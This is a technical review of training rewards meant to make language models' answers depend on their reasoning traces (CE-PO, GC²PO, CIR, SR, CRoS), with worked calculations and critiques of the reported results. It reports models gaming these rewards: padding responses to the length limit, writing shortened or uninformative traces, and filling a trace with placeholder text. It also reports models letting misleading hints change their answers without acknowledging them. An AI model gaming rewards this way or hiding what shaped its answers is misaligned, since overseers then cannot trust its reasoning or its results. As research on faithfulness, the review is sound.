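A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. CE-PO takes the log-probability that the model assigns to a later span $B$ and calculates its gradient with respect to the embeddings of an earlier span $A$:

$$J_{AB} = \frac{\partial \log p(B)}{\partial E(A)}$$

The result is a matrix with one row for each token of $A$. Large entries in a row mean that the token's embedding strongly affects how likely $B$ is. If the trace includes the statement that a shelf is close to the dock, and the model rejects the shelf for that reason, the row for "dock" should have large entries.

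The prompt can influence the answer directly or through the reasoning, and CE-PO is designed to isolate the direct route. It builds a template for the indirect route by combining the prompt-to-reasoning matrix with the average direction of the reasoning-to-answer gradients. It then subtracts the part of the prompt-to-answer matrix that lies along this template. For example, if the prompt-to-answer gradient is (3, 4) and the template points along (1, 0), then (0, 4) remains. This correction is rough. A different prompt would have led the model to write different reasoning, which is the most obvious indirect effect, but the gradient never included it because it is computed with the text of the reasoning held fixed.

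Some of the sensitivity that remains has nothing to do with meaning. A model might react strongly to the first few tokens of any prompt, whatever they say. To find such habits, CE-PO shuffles the tokens of the earlier span four times. (For the direct link it shuffles the reasoning too.) Shuffling preserves length and vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning. The method averages the gradients from the shuffled versions, takes the directions $U$ that dominate this average, and removes them from the original matrix:

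$$\hat J_{AB} = J_{AB} - UU^\top J_{AB}$$

These directions are patterns over token positions. The correction is therefore better suited to reducing a model's sensitivity to the start of a prompt than its reliance on a particular word, since the word moves when the tokens are shuffled. An appendix describes a shortcut that needs less computation but removes only one direction.

Finally, CE-PO reduces the matrix to one number. Any matrix has a list of singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure its strength along independent directions. The link score is the share of the total energy that belongs to the strongest direction:

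$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$$

Wang and colleagues pass no gradient through the final score, although they call the signal differentiable. The trainer treats the score as a plain number, so it is an auxiliary reward and not a regulariser. Because the score depends on the policy's own weights, the same response can earn a different reward later in training. They prove a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy, but the proof assumes that the reward stays fixed during the update. It also assumes that nuisance changes, such as added length, bring no advantage, which is what the method has to achieve in practice.

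### Concentration without strength

The score measures how concentrated the reasoning's influence on the answer is, regardless of its strength. For example, a reasoning-to-answer matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 scores $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. A matrix with singular values of 0.003 and 0.001 also scores 0.9, although the reasoning has a thousandth of the influence on the answer.

Ignoring scale is reasonable because a reward for large gradients would tend to favour less confident answers. At the model's output, the gradient of a token's log-probability is proportional to $1-p$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.001 as the model's confidence rises from 50% to 99.9%. But dividing out the scale also discards the quantity most needed to test dependence, so a model whose answer is nearly fixed before it writes any reasoning can still get a high score for the reasoning-to-answer link.

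*Grad2Reward* (2026) also uses gradients as rewards, but it keeps their size. It takes the gradient of the log-probability that an AI judge assigns to its verdict with respect to each token's embedding. It then multiplies this gradient by the embedding to estimate the token's contribution, so the reward is proportional to the gradient's size. This measures the token's influence on the judge's verdict rather than on the model's own answer.

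Concentration is also of doubtful value. If only one token of the trace mattered, the matrix would have a single non-zero row and the score would be 1. If the answer depended equally on ten premises, each pushing in an unrelated direction, the score would be 0.1. A careful argument with many parts can therefore score worse than an answer that depends on one word. The score also doesn't reflect which word that is, so a robot's answer that depends entirely on "red" scores as well as one that depends entirely on "dock".

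Wang and colleagues tested whether the score is related to quality. They took 1,000 responses from Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4o strictly judge both the answer and the reasoning. The 371 responses that passed averaged significantly higher on all three links, with $t$-statistics between 3.15 and 3.55. For groups of this size, that is a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random passing response would outscore a random failing one about 56% of the time. The score is therefore only weakly related to quality, and training tends to weaken such correlations by finding responses that raise the score in other ways.

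A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, but replacing one word with another is never a tiny change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use a first-order approximation, which they prefer to alternatives that need more compute and are less stable. Methods that alter the text itself avoid this problem. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, for example, masks parts of the reasoning and measures how much the answer's probability drops.

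### Combining the scores with a power mean

CE-PO combines the three link scores with a task reward $r$ in a weighted power mean:

$$R_p = \Big(w_0\, r^p + \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, S_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the link scores. The default weights are 0.7 for the task and 0.1 for each link, with $p = 0.2$. Setting $p = 1$ gives an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of $p$ move the result towards the smallest score, and higher values move it towards the largest.

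Suppose the task reward is 0.9 and every link scores 0.3. The default reward is

$$\big(0.7 \times 0.9^{0.2} + 0.3 \times 0.3^{0.2}\big)^5 \approx 0.66$$

compared with 0.72 for a plain average. If one link then fell to 0.03, the power mean would drop to 0.57 and the plain average only to 0.69. The exponent therefore determines how much a model can gain by fixing its weakest link. The table repeats the calculation for the four exponents tested on Llama 3 8B.

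| Exponent $p$ | Reward, links at 0.3 | Reward, links at 0.6 | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 47.97% |
| 0.2 (default) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 50.65% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 46.22% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 42.91% |

At $p = 10$ the links barely affect the reward, and accuracy is close to the 43.83% the model reached with the task reward alone.

The task reward is BERTScore, which compares the answer with the reference by the similarity of their representations in another language model. Wang and colleagues chose it because, like the link scores, it varies continuously between 0 and 1. But it does not check correctness, and a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one. In one of their training questions, about a legal ruling, the plaintiff bears the burden "to timely allege facts supporting equitable tolling" in the correct option, and the burden to allege facts that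 establish jurisdiction in a wrong one. The two options share much of their wording, so a model that picks the wrong one may still receive a substantial reward.

### Results on five models

The researchers trained five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on causal puzzles, legal rulings, hard mathematics and questions with an "if" clause. They tested the models on four other datasets, BBEHMATH (multi-step arithmetic), CLadder (questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals), LegalBench (legal cases) and LogiQA (deductive logic). They compared CE-PO, applied to both PPO and GRPO, with the same algorithms using BERTScore as the only reward.

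| Average accuracy (%) | Untrained | Best trained baseline | Best CE-PO version | Gain over trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.98 | 39.09 | 45.56 | 6.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.25 | 51.99 | 54.34 | 2.35 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 42.20 | 42.93 | 45.10 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.16 | 31.17 | 39.38 | 8.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.55 | 43.83 | 49.36 | 5.53 |

The abstract reports an average improvement over baselines of 5.49 points and a maximum of 9.58. These are the GRPO version's leads over the untrained models. CE-PO's lead over the best trained baseline is about 2.2 to 8.2 points. The table slightly favours CE-PO because it uses the better of its two versions for each model, but comparing each algorithm with its own baseline gives similar averages, 4.5 points for GRPO and 5.2 for PPO. On CLadder, the test closest to causal reasoning, the best CE-PO version beat the best trained baseline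 by 2 to 12 points.

The gains are substantial and appear on every model, but the baseline is weak. Training on BERTScore alone barely improved most of the models and sometimes made them worse, which is unsurprising for a reward that measures similarity to a reference answer. Most of the questions have short answers that a program or a judge could mark right or wrong, yet the comparison leaves out ordinary GRPO with a correctness reward. It therefore does not show that CE-PO would improve on the usual method.

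"Accuracy" here also covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to reject any response with gaps or contradictions in its reasoning, even if the answer was right. CE-PO could therefore score higher by producing more right answers or traces that the judge found more convincing. Models trained with CE-PO used more words associated with causes and reasoning, which Wang and colleagues see as evidence that training strengthened stepwise inference. A purely stylistic change would also increase the use of these words, and might well lead the judge to accept more responses.

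The reported variation comes from sampling each trained model four times, so it does not include differences between training runs. A smaller test on unfamiliar subjects used 200 questions each on programming, advanced science and common misconceptions. Qwen3 4B improved most on programming and least on misconceptions. With 200 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy figure can reach 3.5 percentage points, so small differences in that test mean little.

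### Removing parts of the reward

The ablations are more informative than the main results. Without the shuffling step, Qwen3 4B learned to write longer responses until their average length approached the 2,048-token limit, whereas with shuffling the average stayed well below it. Wang and colleagues explain that padding can make gradients larger and concentrate them in one direction. Only the concentration can affect a score that ignores gradient size.

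They also changed the reward for Llama 3 8B in several ways.

| Reward used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 43.55% |
| BERTScore alone | 43.83% |
| Three link scores, no task reward | 46.89% |
| Full CE-PO | 50.65% |
| Without prompt → reasoning | 30.32% |
| Without reasoning → answer | 32.15% |
| Without prompt → answer | 27.82% |
| Binary judge instead of BERTScore | 43.04% |

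(The main results give 49.36% for full CE-PO on the same model, so a difference of about a point in this table may be noise.)

Dropping any one link left the model far worse than it was before training. A reward with two link scores did at least 11 points worse than one with none, though it should have done better if each score added some useful pressure. These runs also raised the weight on BERTScore from 0.7 to 0.8, but that cannot explain the drop, since BERTScore alone did no harm. Wang and colleagues report that responses became longer again in these runs even with shuffling, so shuffling does not close the length loophole by itself. The loophole seems to stay closed only with all three links, and no theory explains why three should be enough.

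The entire gain disappeared with the binary judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong verdicts are sensitive to the judge's instructions and can make training oscillate. The power mean may also explain the loss. If the task reward is 0 and every link scores $s$, the total is $(0.3\, s^{0.2})^5 = 0.00243\,s$. Wrong answers therefore get almost no reward, which resembles giving the causal reward only to correct answers. But when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales these tiny rewards back up to full strength, as it does when the causal weight is small. Such groups are probably common with hard questions and only six responses per prompt, and the policy would then train on the link scores alone.

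That is not necessarily disastrous, since training on link scores without any task reward raised accuracy by about 3 points. This is the most surprising result in the table, because the link scores never use the answer key. The scores may be higher for better reasoning, or reinforcing almost any varying score may help this model a little. Only a run with random link scores, like the control in Gwak and Ritter's experiments, could separate these explanations.

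Milder changes also reduced accuracy, which fell to 45.97% when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 was added to the task reward and to 45.90% when the task weight was lowered to 0.5. Wang and colleagues describe the result with noise as evidence of robustness, but more than half of the gain over the untrained model disappeared. They chose the default settings after extensive experiments, and the ablations use the same four test sets as the main results. If those sets influenced the choice, the 50.65% is somewhat inflated. A designer using CE-PO on a new task would probably need to tune it again and monitor response length while doing so.

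The experiments do not directly test whether CE-PO makes a model's answers depend more on its reasoning traces. The abstract mentions robustness to small counterfactual edits, but the tables report judged accuracy on fixed questions. Researchers could test this by editing a trained model's traces and counting how often its answers change.

### Perturbing the model's representation of each step

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, from a team that overlaps with Gu and colleagues, also looks inside the model but rewards nearly the opposite property. Its method, Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization (GC²PO), divides a response into steps. After each step it takes the network's internal representation $u$ of the last token, which determines the probabilities $q$ of the possible answers. It then perturbs $u$ several times to get new representations $\tilde u$, and calculates

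$$R_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\|q(\cdot \mid u) - q(\cdot \mid \tilde u)\|^2/\tau}\Big] + \lambda_{\text{exp}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\tilde u\|^2}{\|u\|^2}\right]$$

The left-hand term, stability, is highest when the perturbations leave the answer probabilities unchanged. The right-hand term, expressiveness, is low if the perturbations shrink the representation towards zero. The idea is that small perturbations should disrupt a lucky shortcut but not a step that captures the logic of a problem.

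Stability also rises with the model's confidence, whether or not its answer is right. Suppose there are two possible answers, $\tau = 0.1$, and a perturbation shifts the log-odds by 1 against the model's preferred answer. Stability is then 0.30 if the model was 60% confident, 0.71 if it was 90% confident, and almost exactly 1 if it was 99.9% confident. A robot that is certain that red shelves drop packages would therefore be very stable, even if it were wrong.

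Expressiveness may not distinguish between steps at all. If the noise is Gaussian, equally likely to point in any direction, and typically one tenth as long as $u$, then the squared length of $\tilde u$ averages 1.01 times that of $u$, whether the step is sound or empty.

The paper nevertheless claims that any policy with the highest possible $R_{\text{cf}}$ block-identifies the true causal variables. Roughly, this means that $u$ contains all the information about the causes, as a group, and nothing about irrelevant features such as wording. A further theorem bounds the policy's distance from an ideal one that responds only to causes. It assumes that the internal space divides neatly into causal and non-causal parts, and that the perturbations cover every direction of the non-causal part. Choosing such perturbations requires knowing which directions are non-causal, which is what the method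 is supposed to discover. Noise in all directions would also disturb the causes, and the stability term would then penalise answers that depend on them. A model that gives the same answer whatever $u$ contains gets perfect stability, so the reward formula cannot support the block-identification claim without further assumptions.

GC²PO adds this reward to the usual outcome reward $R_{\text{out}}$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a response with $L$ steps, each step gets $R_{\text{out}}/L + 0.8\,R_{\text{cf}}$. With $\lambda_{\text{exp}} = 0.9$, if a typical step has a stability of 0.9 and an expressiveness of 1, its $R_{\text{cf}}$ is 1.8, which adds 1.44 to the total whether or not the answer is right. A right answer in five steps then totals 8.2, and a wrong one in six steps totals 8.64. If both responses have the same number of tokens, the wrong one ranks higher.

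The method then distributes each step's score among its tokens, giving more to tokens to which the policy assigned low probability. It averages these token scores over the whole response, so the same total score gives twice the average when the response has half as many tokens. This may be one reason why GC²PO's responses are shorter than those of other methods.

The formula multiplies the whole response's advantage by a ratio that is never negative, so every token in a response gets an advantage with the same sign. This contradicts another claim in the paper, that useless steps in a correct response can receive negative advantages. When a response is below average, its most stable steps receive the largest penalties. GCPO, the team's earlier method, has a similar problem with wrong answers that fit its reference well.

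Despite these problems, GC²PO had the highest average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for all three models in the main comparison.

| Average accuracy (%) | Base model | GRPO | GCPO | GC²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60.3 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.3 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 71.8 |

It beat GCPO, the strongest alternative, by 0.9 to 2.2 points and needed about 1.2 times the training resources of GRPO. Shorter responses alone do not explain the gain, because an ordinary length penalty lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The baselines are also stronger than those for CE-PO, since GRPO here trained on correct answers. This is reasonable evidence that something in the combined reward helps with mathematics.

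They provide little evidence about whether the model's representations isolate causes, because nobody has specified the true causal variables of a competition problem. Researchers could test this on problems built from a known causal graph, like those Lu and colleagues used. They could change either a cause or only the wording, and see which change affects $u$.

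## Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Gradients describe only tiny changes to a model's representation of its reasoning. A more direct test is to edit the reasoning text and have the model answer again. If the answer depends on the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should change the answer. Several research teams have turned this test into an auxiliary reward. It applies to the reasoning trace, whereas a reward for consistency across altered questions applies to the model's knowledge of causes. Its weakness is that a model's answers can become easier to disturb without its reasoning getting any better.

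### Cutting the trace short

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from a team at Stanford University, defines a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut the trace after $k$ tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. They compare each of these probabilities with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens:

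$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 1 when measured in bits.

Suppose a model has to choose one of ten shelves for a package. It writes four lines of reasoning and then gives its answer a probability of 0.95. The table shows the probability of that answer when the trace is cut short before each line, instead of after every token.

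| What the trace does | No lines | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows the choice line by line | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Justifies an answer that was already fixed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Finds the answer in line 1, then checks it | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Contains nothing useful until line 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

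The trace that only justifies a fixed answer scores zero, as it should. But the trace whose content all comes at the end scores highest, and the trace in which the model checks its work scores less than half as much as the one in which the choice narrows gradually.

A companion score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether somebody else could follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace $t$ to get $t'$, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question $q$ and once without it:

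$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbb{1}\{\hat y(q, t') = \hat y(t')\}$$

If the trace is complete, the reader shouldn't need the question. The formula compares the reader's two answers only with each other, so, taken literally, it would count two replies of "no answer found" as agreement. The team's near-zero scores for vague traces suggest that this rarely happened.

A clear derivation that the model wrote after settling on its answer has high SR but low CIR. Private shorthand that the model relies on has the opposite scores.

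### What outcome reward does to the two scores

The Stanford team trained Qwen2.5 3B separately on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, using GRPO and outcome rewards. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

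The likely explanation is that the model could do many of these tasks without writing out its reasoning. The researchers also trained models to answer directly. Compared with these, the models trained to reason were on average about 5 points less accurate on tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, and about 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B learned to fill its trace for a number puzzle with "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

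Harder problems gave the opposite result. On the most difficult level of a standard mathematics dataset, outcome reward raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. So outcome reward can support reasoning that the answer depends on when the model can't succeed without reasoning. The results on the 40 puzzles are weak evidence about larger models on difficult problems, because the models tested had at most 7 billion parameters and their traces had at most 1,024 tokens.

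Other research has mixed results. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which outcome training made reasoning more faithful at first but then stopped helping. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a drop in faithfulness of 10 to 14 points with no loss of accuracy.

### Worked examples and added rewards

The Stanford team tried two remedies. For eight tasks with scores near zero, it had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. It trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, then applied ordinary outcome training. The table gives approximate final scores.

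| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the solutions and reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model learns from the solutions how to do the task as well as how to write about it, so the gain doesn't show that causally important reasoning is more accurate in itself. But it took only 64 examples to change the traces.

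The other remedy, which needs no examples, adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward with a weight of 1, for right and wrong answers alike. Each reward generally raised both scores, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome reward alone. A rise in CIR after training on CIR is weak evidence because the training optimised CIR directly. The rise in SR is more convincing because a separate model computes it. A model might still have gamed the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so the team also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and it rose too.

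With either reward, traces contained more concrete steps and calculations but less varied language. Neither reward reliably raised accuracy on tasks that the model almost always failed, which makes sense because neither provides information about how to solve a problem.

### How models game truncation and inserted errors

In *CRoS*, a study from the University of North Carolina, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much worse effects. They trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle, one about relationships between people and one about filling number grids. Besides CIR and SR, they tried two rewards based on older tests of reasoning, both of which measure how often the answer changes. Early Answering cuts the trace at five points, and Adding Mistakes inserts a false conclusion and lets the model continue from there.

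Both truncation rewards made the traces shorter and less informative. Traces averaged 1,890 tokens with outcome reward, 350 with Early Answering and 316 with CIR. A judge model rated 52% of steps as informative under outcome reward, 41% under Early Answering and 31% under CIR. Only 27% of the Early Answering traces and 30% of the CIR traces explicitly derived the final answer.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to leave out useful information, which makes the answer closer to a guess and so more likely to change when the trace is cut. This explanation fits Early Answering, because a model that picks one of ten shelves at random will pick a different one 90% of the time when it answers again, even though its trace has no influence. It doesn't fit CIR, because random guessing gives the answer the same probability before and after the cut. A better explanation for CIR is the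 pattern in the shelf table, where delaying the useful content raises the score and checking the answer lowers it.

Adding Mistakes more directly discourages checking. Suppose the inserted mistake is a claim that a shelf is far from the dock, which contradicts the prompt. The model earns the extra reward if it accepts the claim and changes its answer, but not if it detects the contradiction and keeps its right answer. Words such as "wait" or "actually", a rough sign of self-correction, appeared in 12% of traces with this reward and 18% with outcome reward. In a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, 31% of steps included a trial calculation with this reward, compared with 80% with outcome reward.

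*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes a reward with the same flaw. The method deletes a random step, then rewards the model if the answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same. It would usually penalise the model for a step that double-checks a correct result.

Removing text can also disturb a model regardless of the text's content. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B to decide whether an assistant should interrupt a group conversation. It gave an extra reward when a decision was correct and truncating the reasoning trace changed it. Before this training, with its reasoning mode off, the model interrupted at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so truncation tended to push it towards interrupting. Replacing the missing text with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions than truncation did. The model can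 therefore earn the reward by depending on the presence of a normal-looking block of reasoning, whatever that block contains.

In their experiment, the reward did not increase the behaviour it targeted. A control for filler showed that the content of the reasoning had a modest effect on decisions before training, and this effect changed little afterwards.

### Shuffling the steps

CRoS, which stands for Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs (chains of thought), keeps every step of the trace and changes only the order. It treats each non-empty line as a step. For a trace $s$ that leads to an answer $a$, the score is

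$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde s^{(j)})$$

where $\tilde s^{(j)}$ is a shuffled copy and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the initial model gives to $a$ after reading the question and the trace. The method uses $M = 2$ shuffles and tries to avoid ones that stay close to the original order. In a four-line trace, for example, at least three of the six pairs of lines should change places. If a one-token answer has probability 0.95 after the original trace and 0.60 and 0.70 after the two shuffles, the score is $\ln 0.95 - (\ln 0.60 + \ln 0.70)/2 \approx 0.38$.

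The size of $F$ varies a lot between questions, so Yu and colleagues rank the correct responses in each group instead of using the raw score. The causal reward is

$$R_{\text{CRoS}} = 0.3\left(\frac{2(\mathrm{rank} - 1)}{n - 1} - 1\right)$$

for $n$ correct responses, with the highest score ranked $n$. If four of eight responses are right, their total rewards are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, leaving aside a small bonus for format. Wrong answers get no causal reward, so they always earn less than right ones. When all eight responses are right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation still cancels the 0.3, and the update depends entirely on the ranking.

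The researchers then tested the models on five unseen kinds of puzzle where reasoning is known to help. They used 100 problems of each kind in the main test and 500 in a later one.

| Training reward | Accuracy on trained tasks (%) | Unseen tasks, main test (%) | Unseen tasks, larger test (%) | Average trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 1,331 |
| Outcome only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 1,890 |
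| Outcome + Early Answering | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 350 |
| Outcome + CIR | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 316 |
| Outcome + Adding Mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 754 |
| Outcome + SR | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | |
| Outcome + CRoS | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 1,762 |

CRoS leads in both tests of unseen tasks, but its lead over outcome reward is 5.0 points in the smaller test and only 1.3 in the larger. With 2,500 problems, 1.3 points is about one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. The lead in the larger test is 1.7 points when averaged over five levels of difficulty. A 12-billion-parameter model also did better with CRoS, averaging 53.6% over those levels compared with 50.6% for outcome reward, although it did slightly worse on the hardest problems. CRoS therefore seems likely to improve accuracy slightly, but probably by less than 5 points. The harm from CIR and Early Answering is much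 clearer, since both lowered accuracy by about 8 to 9 points in the larger test.

Ranking the score matters a great deal. With the raw score and a weight of 1, CRoS averaged 34.5% across the five difficulty levels in the main test, below the 38.0% for outcome reward. With ranking and a weight of 0.3, it averaged 41.3%. But CIR with the same ranking and weight averaged only 34.1%, so ranking alone doesn't explain why CRoS does better.

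Yu and colleagues also report better reasoning with CRoS, because a judge model more often found both a right answer and sound reasoning in its responses. For single responses, the rate was 19.4% with CRoS and 18.8% with outcome reward. However, CRoS also gave more right answers overall, 45.8% compared with 44.2%. About 42% of the right answers therefore had sound reasoning with either method, the same proportion as for the untrained model. CRoS seems to have produced more right answers without making the reasoning behind each one any sounder.

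### Why the two studies disagree about accuracy

On the training tasks, the two studies nearly agree. The Stanford team found that the CIR reward left accuracy about the same, and the North Carolina team measured a loss of 2 points. The large loss appears on unseen tasks, whereas the Stanford comparison used training tasks. A model with a short, uninformative trace may do well enough on familiar puzzles but fail on new ones that it has to work through.

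The models' traces also differed under outcome reward alone. In the Stanford experiments, outcome reward often made the traces collapse into vague plans, and adding CIR restored some concrete steps. Gemma's traces under outcome reward averaged 1,890 tokens, well above the Stanford limit of 1,024, and adding CIR cut them by more than 80%. Both effects fit the definition of CIR, which gives low scores to empty traces and to long ones in which the model keeps checking an answer it has already found. CIR may therefore improve traces that would otherwise be nearly empty but damage those that were already long and useful.

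The training data matter too. When Yu and colleagues trained only on the number grids, CIR scored 43.4% on unseen tasks, compared with 39.2% for outcome reward and 45.0% for CRoS. When they trained on five kinds of game, CIR scored 39.2%, outcome reward 40.8% and CRoS 41.0%. Some of this may be chance. Mendi and Bent repeated one reward with three random seeds and found more variation between those runs than between different rewards. The studies also used different model families, and only the Stanford team gave the causal reward to wrong answers.

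### What a frozen reader can show

A truncation reward depends on how the policy reacts to a damaged trace, so the policy can raise the reward by becoming more fragile. CRoS avoids this by scoring traces with a frozen copy of the initial model. However, this score measures how the trace affects the frozen copy, not how the policy uses it. After 300 training steps, the policy might choose an answer from the prompt alone and still write an orderly derivation that the frozen copy finds easier to follow in the original order. That trace would get a high score even though the policy's answer didn't depend on it. In this respect, CRoS is closer to SR than to CIR.

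Order is also an imperfect sign of good reasoning. The steps in "Start with 25, double it, subtract 7" have to stay in order, but a list of which shelves stand near the dock is valid in any order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three large models read their own traces with the lines shuffled, then answer immediately. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after shuffling, in percent.

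| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 58.1 → 55.6 | 55.9 → 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.3 → 90.9 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 50.3 → 43.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 671B | 88.7 → 89.7 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than half a point, which is true for mathematics but not for programming. These traces usually state the answer somewhere, so a model may only need to find it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) makes the related point that a model has to write its intermediate results before its conclusion, but a reader can understand them in another order. So even if shuffling the steps makes little difference, they may still have been useful when the model wrote them.

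This is a problem for CRoS, because a sound trace that states its answer clearly may get a low score. The score could still separate better traces from worse ones, since it measures changes in probability that are too small to alter an answer, and the reader is a much smaller model. But some of those changes may occur because shuffled text is odd, much as filler disturbed the model in *Why2Speak*. Another reason for caution about probabilities is that *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) found that choosing among responses by the model's confidence worked about as well when researchers had shuffled or truncated the reasoning.

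A policy could also game the score. Because CRoS splits the trace at line breaks, it could put "the answer is" on one line and the number on the next, or refer to earlier results only as "that" and "it". Shuffling would then do more damage even though the reasoning was no better. The published results don't suggest that this happened on a large scale, since 74% of CRoS traces explicitly derived the answer.

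Yu and colleagues claim that CRoS is less sensitive to changes in content. To support this, they inserted an answer-revealing sentence at different places in a trace. Early Answering scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, Adding Mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54, and CRoS from 0.07 to 0.12. The CRoS range is the narrowest, but the scores use different scales. The highest CRoS score was about 70% above the lowest, compared with 50% for Adding Mistakes.

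*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the structure of training so that information about the answer has to pass through the reasoning. It does not score dependence as a reward, so the policy has no dependence score to exploit.

### More open about hints, and easier to mislead

The strongest evidence that CRoS changes what a model reveals in its trace comes from a test with misleading hints. Yu and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly and added a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a user's opinion or a metadata field. When the model switched to the wrong answer, they checked whether it acknowledged the hint in its trace.

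| | Untrained | Outcome reward | CIR | CRoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the hint | 20.2% | 18.8% | 10.7% | 34.0% |
| Acknowledged it, strict count | 12.1% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.191 | 0.218 |

The strict count includes only traces that explicitly mention the hint, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lenient judge. In one example, the task is to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The CRoS model calculates the right answer, 0.234375, notes that the metadata indicate 0.24609375, and gives that number instead, so a reader of the trace can tell why the final answer is wrong. A model trained with Adding Mistakes writes down the right multiplication but reports the wrong product and doesn't mention the metadata.

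But the CRoS model still gave the wrong answer, and its sycophancy score was the highest of all the models tested. If that score is the share of answers that hints changed, then hints changed about $0.218 \times 0.66 = 14\%$ of answers *without* acknowledgement under CRoS, compared with $0.139 \times 0.81 = 11\%$ under outcome reward. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages over different kinds of hint, but it suggests that unacknowledged influence can increase even when the rate of acknowledgement rises.

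CRoS also made the model less willing to decline questions that it couldn't answer. Its refusal rate was 64.9% on one test of such questions, compared with 68.7% for outcome reward, and fell from 7.6% to 4.0% on another and from 50.7% to 47.1% on a third. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more likely to carry a doubtful answer from the trace into its response, and that this may be an inherent drawback of stronger dependence. That is plausible, since an answer that depends on the reasoning is only as good as that reasoning. But CIR also increased sycophancy, even though it isn't clear that CIR made the model rely more on its reasoning.

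### Single tokens and images

Two methods apply similar ideas to models that process both images and text. *Hacking Hallucinations of MLLMs with Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each token of a response for "causal completeness", which combines sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is meant to measure how much including the token improves the answer, and necessity is meant to measure how much slightly disturbing the token harms the answer. GRPO's advantage then includes a weighted sum of the two scores. As written, however, the necessity score is the reward for the answer *after* the disturbance, so a token scores higher if disturbing it leaves a correct answer correct than if disturbing it makes the answer wrong.

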